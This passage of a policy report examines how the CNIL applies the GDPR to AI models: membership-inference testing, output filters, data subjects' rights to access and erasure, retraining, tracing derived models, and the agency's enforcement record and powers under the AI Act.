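Suppose a tester has 10,000 records, and the developer used 5,000 of them in training. A membership inference test flags 5% of the training records and 0.1% of the others. That is 250 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, so 98% of the flags are right. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of training records that the test flags and the share of other records that it does not flag. Here it is (5% + 99.9%) / 2, or about 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

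An attacker could be nearly certain that 250 particular records were in the training set, but a developer that reported only the 52% would make the model look almost perfectly private. The EDPB's condition must hold for any person, so the 4,750 training records that the test missed do not make up for the 250 it found. People with unusual records may well be most at risk, like the patients from the under-represented areas in the lung cancer example.

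The 98% figure also depends on half the records having been in the training set. If only 100 of the 10,000 had been, the same test would flag 5 correctly and about 10 wrongly, so only a third of its flags would be right. A developer should therefore report how many records an attacker could identify with confidence, and how much the attacker would need to know beforehand.

### What recent measurements show

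In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) audited eight language models, three open-source and five available through an interface, to measure how much the models associate with people's names. They also built a tool that lets people check what a model associates with them, and ran studies with EU residents. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reported interim results from two studies with 458 participants in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted 11 of 50 personal features of ordinary people with at least 60% accuracy.

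These results do not show that GPT-4o memorised anything about the participants. A model can often guess someone's gender or first language from the name alone, and 60% accuracy means much more for a feature with many possible values than for one with two. To apply the CNIL's threshold, a tester would need to know whether the model does better on people in its training data than on similar people outside it. The results also do not show that GPT-4o is anonymous, because a model that holds little information about most people may still have memorised data about a few.

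Outsiders can rarely make that comparison, because developers seldom publish their training data. The developer is usually best placed to run the decisive tests, but it also gains the most from a finding of anonymity. The CNIL therefore has to rely heavily on the developer's records. The EDPB wants the records to show who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority cannot use these records to confirm that the anonymisation measures were effective, it can find that the developer has failed to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR.

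### Building a system around a model that is not anonymous

A developer whose model fails the analysis can apply the GDPR to it, or build the model into a system that prevents users from extracting personal data. If the system makes extraction sufficiently unlikely, using it may fall outside the GDPR, even though the model itself is still covered. For example, the hospital could let doctors use its model only through an application that removes personal data from the output.

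The CNIL allows this only if no user, even a malicious one, can access the model directly or recover it through the system by any means reasonably likely to be used. The developer can also restrict who uses the system, alter the model's outputs, log access and encrypt the model. Contract terms that forbid extraction can supplement these measures but not replace them. This approach is of little use for a model that anyone can download, since its users have the parameters themselves.

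Users can get around output filters. For example, a filter that blocks a telephone number in its usual format may miss the same number written out in words, and the number is still in the model. The CNIL asks developers to take account of known ways around filters. It requires attack tests on the system in all cases, but on a model alone only in most cases. The tests can include attempts to gain access to the model through the system.

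However, testing does not fully answer the objection. The EDPB and the CNIL warn that a system that resists one attack may not resist another. A successful test is good evidence that the filter stops the methods tested, but little evidence that it would stop methods nobody has invented yet. The CNIL also recommends that the system's provider give users enough documentation to check its claim. Without that documentation, a company that buys the system must take the provider's word that the GDPR does not apply.

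### When a finding of anonymity proves wrong

The CNIL recommends that developers repeat the analysis regularly and give users a way to report incidents, because a developer may have overlooked a weakness or researchers may invent a better attack. If someone extracts personal data, the developer should stop others from exploiting the weakness and try to find out whether anyone else already has.

The developer must also consider whether the extraction is a data breach under the GDPR. If so, it must document the breach, notify the CNIL within 72 hours if there is a risk to people, and tell those people if the risk is high. In serious cases the CNIL may require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

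The CNIL accepts that a developer may not be liable for a breach if it carried out a sufficient, well-documented analysis, an unforeseeable technical advance then made extraction possible, and the developer responded properly. This treats a careful developer reasonably, but it leaves the remaining risk with the people whose data was used for training. The risk is greatest for models that have already been downloaded, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

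### PANAME

Few companies have the expertise to run these attacks. The research is scattered, the code often suits experiments better than industrial use, and there is no common standard for the tests. On 26 June 2025 the CNIL and three partners launched PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), an 18-month project to build a software library for testing models and release all or part of it as open source.

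The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) describes how four partners share the project's work. The CNIL manages the project and provides the legal framework. PEReN, a French government centre of expertise on digital platforms, does most of the development. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributes its knowledge of attacks on IT systems. IPoP, a research project within a national cybersecurity programme, leads the scientific work.

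In February 2026, the CNIL began looking for unpaid testers from public and private organisations established in the EU. A workshop on 13 April was to open a first phase for all selected testers, with an optional second phase for those who had contributed most. The partners planned to publish the library in autumn 2026.

The application form asks testers which attacks they want to try, and gives membership inference, attribute inference and model inversion as examples. It also asks whether they can load the model directly, connect to it through an internal interface or supply precomputed predictions, and whether they can provide substitute models. The tests may involve processing personal data, so each tester needs a legal basis and must keep the work secure.

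The library is meant to make some of the tests in a status analysis easier to run, not to certify models as anonymous. Developers will still have to decide which attacks are realistic and whether the remaining likelihood is insignificant. The 18 months end in December 2026, and at the start of that month the partners do not appear to have announced a release. The CNIL instructed developers in July 2025 to test their models, and they have had to find or write their own tools since then.

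## Whether people are protected in practice

If a model is not anonymous, people have rights over it as well as over the dataset used to train it. To use these rights, a person must first learn that a developer has their data. The developer must then be able to find the data and change or remove it, which is much harder with a chatbot trained on the web than with a list of customers.

### What a developer must tell people

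The GDPR normally requires an organisation to inform each person individually, even if it got the data from someone else. A developer may publish a general notice on its website instead if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. The CNIL often accepts this for pseudonymised data scraped from the web, where the developer does not know whom to contact.

Some contributors to the 2024 consultation wanted the CNIL to presume, for every large language model, that informing people individually would take disproportionate effort. The CNIL refused to presume this from the volume of data alone. It does accept a general notice where a developer lawfully collects low-risk data from many sites that people know to be public, such as open encyclopaedias.

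A developer that used only a few sources generally has to name them. If it used many, it can list categories of sources and name a few main or typical ones. The CNIL's draft had asked for more detail, including the domain names and addresses of scraped pages. Many contributors objected that the GDPR does not explicitly require this, that it would reveal trade secrets, and that it could help attackers extract data from the model. Others replied that people generally never find out that a developer has used their data. The CNIL kept listing domain names and page addresses as good practice, not a requirement. A developer that reuses someone else's dataset should also give the original controller's contact details, according to *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*.

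The CNIL says a notice is meant to let people work out whether the processing concerns them. A notice that lists "forums, news sites and encyclopaedias" cannot do that for anyone who has ever posted online. The companies got most of what they wanted on this point.

### Finding, correcting and erasing data

The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) describes how to answer requests. Anyone can ask for a copy of their data in a training dataset, including any labels that annotators added. The developer does not have to keep names or other identifiers just to answer such requests, but people can help it find their data by supplying a username, a photograph or a web address.

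Searching the model itself is harder. Each training record affects the parameters slightly, over many rounds of adjustment, and developers generally cannot trace everything the model memorised about one person. The CNIL recommends that developers of generative models keep a set of prompts to test for memorised data. Developers may also ask the person for prompts that appear to reveal their data. A response containing that data doesn't prove that the model memorised it, since the chatbot may have guessed or used a web search.

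If the developer finds that the model has memorised a person's data, it must confirm this to them and give them examples of the output. If it cannot tell, the CNIL recommends that it explain that the model may have memorised their data and, if it still has the dataset, confirm that it used their data for training. The developer must also provide information such as who has received the model and how long the developer will keep it.

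When people ask to have their data corrected or erased, or object to its use, the CNIL's default is for the developer to change the dataset and retrain the model, provided it still has the training data. The developer can retrain periodically to handle many requests at once. The GDPR allows one month to respond, plus two more for complex or numerous requests, so the developer can take up to three months to retrain. Until then, it can filter the model's output.

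If retraining would be disproportionate, the developer can rely on filters for longer, but it must show that they are effective and that users cannot get around them. The CNIL would rather developers use general rules to detect and mask personal data than keep a blacklist of people who have complained. A blacklist changes the model's answers about those people, which could help an attacker identify them.

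Suppose that, in the earlier example of the home repair forum, the company's filters missed a post in which a man mentions his wife's multiple sclerosis. Because the company scraped only one forum, its notice names that forum, and the wife realises that the post may be in the dataset. She sends the company the address of the discussion, and the company finds the post and deletes it because it has no exception that would let it process her health data. It then gives the model the opening words of the post to test whether the model completes the rest. If the model does, the company must tell her and then retrain the model or filter its answers. If the test is inconclusive, she learns only that the model may have memorised the post.

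Had the company scraped thousands of sites, its notice could have referred simply to "discussion forums", and she would probably never have asked.

### Weak rights or unrealistic duties

One contributor to the consultation argued that the GDPR contains no explicit basis for excusing a developer from retraining. An NGO wanted developers to refuse objections only in exceptional cases. Two academics criticised lists of people who have opted out of scraping, because such lists allow scraping and leave individuals to prevent it.

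In its May 2024 report, the European authorities' task force on ChatGPT took the view that developers cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to comply with the GDPR. The CNIL is more lenient, and wrote in February 2025 that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulties may sometimes justify refusing a request.

The default is also weak because a developer that cannot identify people in its dataset does not have to keep the dataset just to answer their requests. Deleting the dataset protects people from a later leak, but it also makes it impossible to retrain the model without a particular person's data. That person can then rely only on filters, which leave the data in the model.

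Criteo argued that people's rights should apply to the training data and not to the model. Other contributors said that retraining a general-purpose model always takes disproportionate money, staff and energy. Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data without retraining from scratch, but Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) describes existing methods as unsuitable for routine use in large production systems. An ideal method would also be quick and cheap, and removing one group's data would not make the model work less well for other groups.

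A third group thought that retraining after every request would be excessive but that retraining every six months, for example, would be reasonable. One company pointed out that developers regularly update most commercial models anyway. This is a good answer to the argument about cost, because leaving a few records out of an already planned training run adds little expense. But it works only if the developer trains the new model from scratch, because a model built on the old one's parameters may retain the memorised data.

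The CNIL replies to both sides that these rights are not absolute. It says developers must weigh, for each request, the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do against their own freedom to conduct business, which depends on the cost and feasibility of the remedy. The harm can also come from false statements, such as an invented criminal record.

In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that draws on many public sources and correctly describes public figures' roles. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. The CNIL warns that if unlearning techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

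The proportionality argument is convincing for these examples, but most people fall between them. A private individual whose telephone number is in a very large model has a stronger claim than a politician, but retraining costs the developer just as much. The likely remedy under the CNIL's approach is a filter. The developer makes the first assessment, knows its own costs and has an obvious reason to find retraining disproportionate. The individual can complain to the CNIL but will rarely have the evidence to dispute the developer's figures.

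### Copies and derived models

When a developer releases a model for download, other people can modify it and publish the result. If the original contained personal data, correcting the original does not correct the copies. The GDPR requires a controller to notify recipients of a correction or erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL recommends giving access through an online interface or at least recording downloads, and using licence terms that require others to pass changes on.

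To study the problem, the CNIL built Genmod, a tool that traces the family tree of models on Hugging Face, a platform that hosted about two million of them in September 2025. A user chooses a model and sees its ancestors, from which others derived it, and its descendants. In the tool's notice, CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d’IA en source ouverte*, the authority explains four kinds of link:

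- fine-tuning, or further training on a specialised dataset;
- quantisation, which rounds the parameters so that the model takes up less memory;
- adapters, which adjust a model with little computing power;
- merging, which combines layers of different models, for instance by averaging their parameters.

The CNIL released Genmod in November 2025. On 26 August 2026, it announced a faster version with an English interface and weekly automatic updates. A search through all generations now takes about 20 seconds on average.

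Genmod cannot show that a descendant, meaning a model derived from another, inherited anyone's data. Berkouk and Charles (2025), in *Open source AI project*, say only that a model derived from one trained on personal data is likely to contain those data. The likelihood must depend on how the model was derived. Rounding the parameters changes a model little, so memorised text will probably survive it, whereas further training or merging may weaken the memorisation. Someone still has to test each descendant. Genmod also misses models that companies keep private, because it relies on public information from Hugging Face. It is useful mainly for deciding which models to test and whom to warn.

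Even when people know who holds a copy of a model, they may not know who must act on their request. The CNIL says that a supplier that connects a chatbot to a database must handle requests about that database, and that a third party that adds its own database is responsible for that one. It is less clear who is responsible for data the model has memorised. The CNIL promised a sheet on how providers and users of a non-anonymous model should divide their duties, and planned separate guidance on open-source models. In July 2026 it still described the sheet as coming soon, and neither document appears to have come out since. If someone asks a company to remove data from a model it downloaded, the company may therefore say that the original developer is responsible, even though the developer may no longer control that copy.

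The CNIL has made more progress on the use of AI in particular sectors. In 2026 it published *IA en contexte de soins* with the Haute Autorité de santé, the French health authority. This guide for health professionals and organisations that deploy AI goes beyond the development phase that the how-to sheets cover.

### Advice to companies

The CNIL has advised innovators mainly through its sandboxes. It supported 12 health projects in 2021 and 10 education projects in 2022. For its sandbox on AI in public services, it selected four projects, helped four more and published the results in April 2025. The 2024–2025 sandbox covered products and services for older people. Participants get advice but must still comply with the GDPR.

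The enhanced support programme gives individual companies longer-term help. It began in 2023 with three companies, including Hugging Face. The CNIL has since advised others, such as the digital services company Docaposte and the lottery operator Française des Jeux.

An authority that has helped a company design a product may hesitate to penalise the company later, and companies may use the authority's advice as a defence. The CNIL openly prefers persuasion. Its president, Marie-Laure Denis, told a parliamentary committee in December 2025 that its philosophy was to obtain compliance first, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 24* (2025). At the same hearing, Éric Martineau, a member of parliament, asked why the CNIL did not impose penalties more systematically, given the growing number of data breaches.

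The case for early advice is particularly strong for AI because a developer that learns before training that it should exclude health forums can filter them out, while one that learns afterwards may have to retrain the model. Advice to a platform such as Hugging Face could also affect many developers at once. But the sandbox figures are counts of projects, not of breaches prevented, and companies that volunteer for advice are probably more careful than average.

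The CNIL's penalties do not suggest general leniency. It imposed 11 in 2018 and 42 in 2023, according to Denis's written answers to Parliament. Over 2024 and 2025 it made 628 inspections, issued 305 formal notices to comply and imposed 148 penalties, with fines totalling more than €535 million. Much of the increase in the number of penalties comes from a simplified procedure introduced in 2022.

By value, most of the CNIL's fines concern cookies and other trackers. Denis told an Assemblée nationale hearing in April 2026 that these fines had totalled €953 million since 2019, including €903 million imposed on the largest foreign platforms (*Compte rendu n° 27*, 2026). The rules on cookies come from a separate EU directive, which lets the CNIL act on its own against these companies, something it often cannot do under the GDPR.

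### The complaints against OpenAI

On 13 April 2023, the day the CNIL opened its procedure on the complaints against OpenAI, the EDPB set up its task force on ChatGPT so that national authorities could coordinate their investigations. OpenAI then had no establishment in the EU, and each authority could act on its own territory.

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI's Irish company became its main establishment in the EU. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment leads on cross-border cases, so the Irish data protection authority became the lead authority for OpenAI. The other authorities cooperate with it and can object to its draft decisions. National investigations into what OpenAI had done before that date could continue.

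As of early December 2026, the CNIL does not appear to have published a decision on the complaints, or a penalty against any other developer for training a generative model. It may have acted without announcing it, since it does not publish every formal notice or reminder. In November 2026 it announced 38 more penalties under its simplified procedure, but it reserves that procedure for cases that raise no particular legal difficulty, and a dispute over ChatGPT is unlikely to qualify.

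Ireland's role only partly explains the CNIL's silence. The 2023 complaints concern OpenAI's conduct before February 2024, which the CNIL could still examine. The CNIL would also normally be the lead authority for a developer with its main establishment in France, such as Mistral AI. It may have been reluctant to penalise companies under rules it was still clarifying, but its guidance has covered most of the open questions since July 2025.

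A complaint made in France can lead to a very large fine elsewhere, but cooperation between authorities can take years, as a case against Uber shows. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the case because Uber's European company is in Amsterdam. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, six years after the complaint. The case concerned automated decisions about drivers, not generative AI.

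### Powers under the AI Act

The CNIL's current powers over AI developers come from the GDPR. It can inspect them, order them to comply and fine them up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For this reason, *Generative AI and data protection* describes data protection authorities as already AI regulators.

The AI Act adds a different role, market surveillance authority, which involves checking AI systems much as other bodies check medicines or toys. In December 2025 Denis told the committee that if Parliament gave it this role, the CNIL would enforce bans on practices such as social scoring and supervise most high-risk systems, in areas including biometrics, education, employment and border control. It would share some of this work with the consumer protection and media regulators. The bans have applied since February 2025, but the CNIL cannot enforce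 them under the Act until French law designates it to do so, which had not happened when Denis spoke.

Even with a designation, the CNIL could not yet enforce the rules on high-risk systems. These rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards were late, as the French Sénat reported, and the EU postponed the rules. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle*, its members proposed 2 December 2027 for the areas listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

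The new role would also do little for people whose data are in a chatbot's training set, because the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the Act. The CNIL's main powers to protect these people will remain those in the GDPR. Denis said that the CNIL's budget was stable between 2024 and 2025 and that staff numbers had changed little, while annual complaints have risen from 7,000 before the GDPR to about 20,000.
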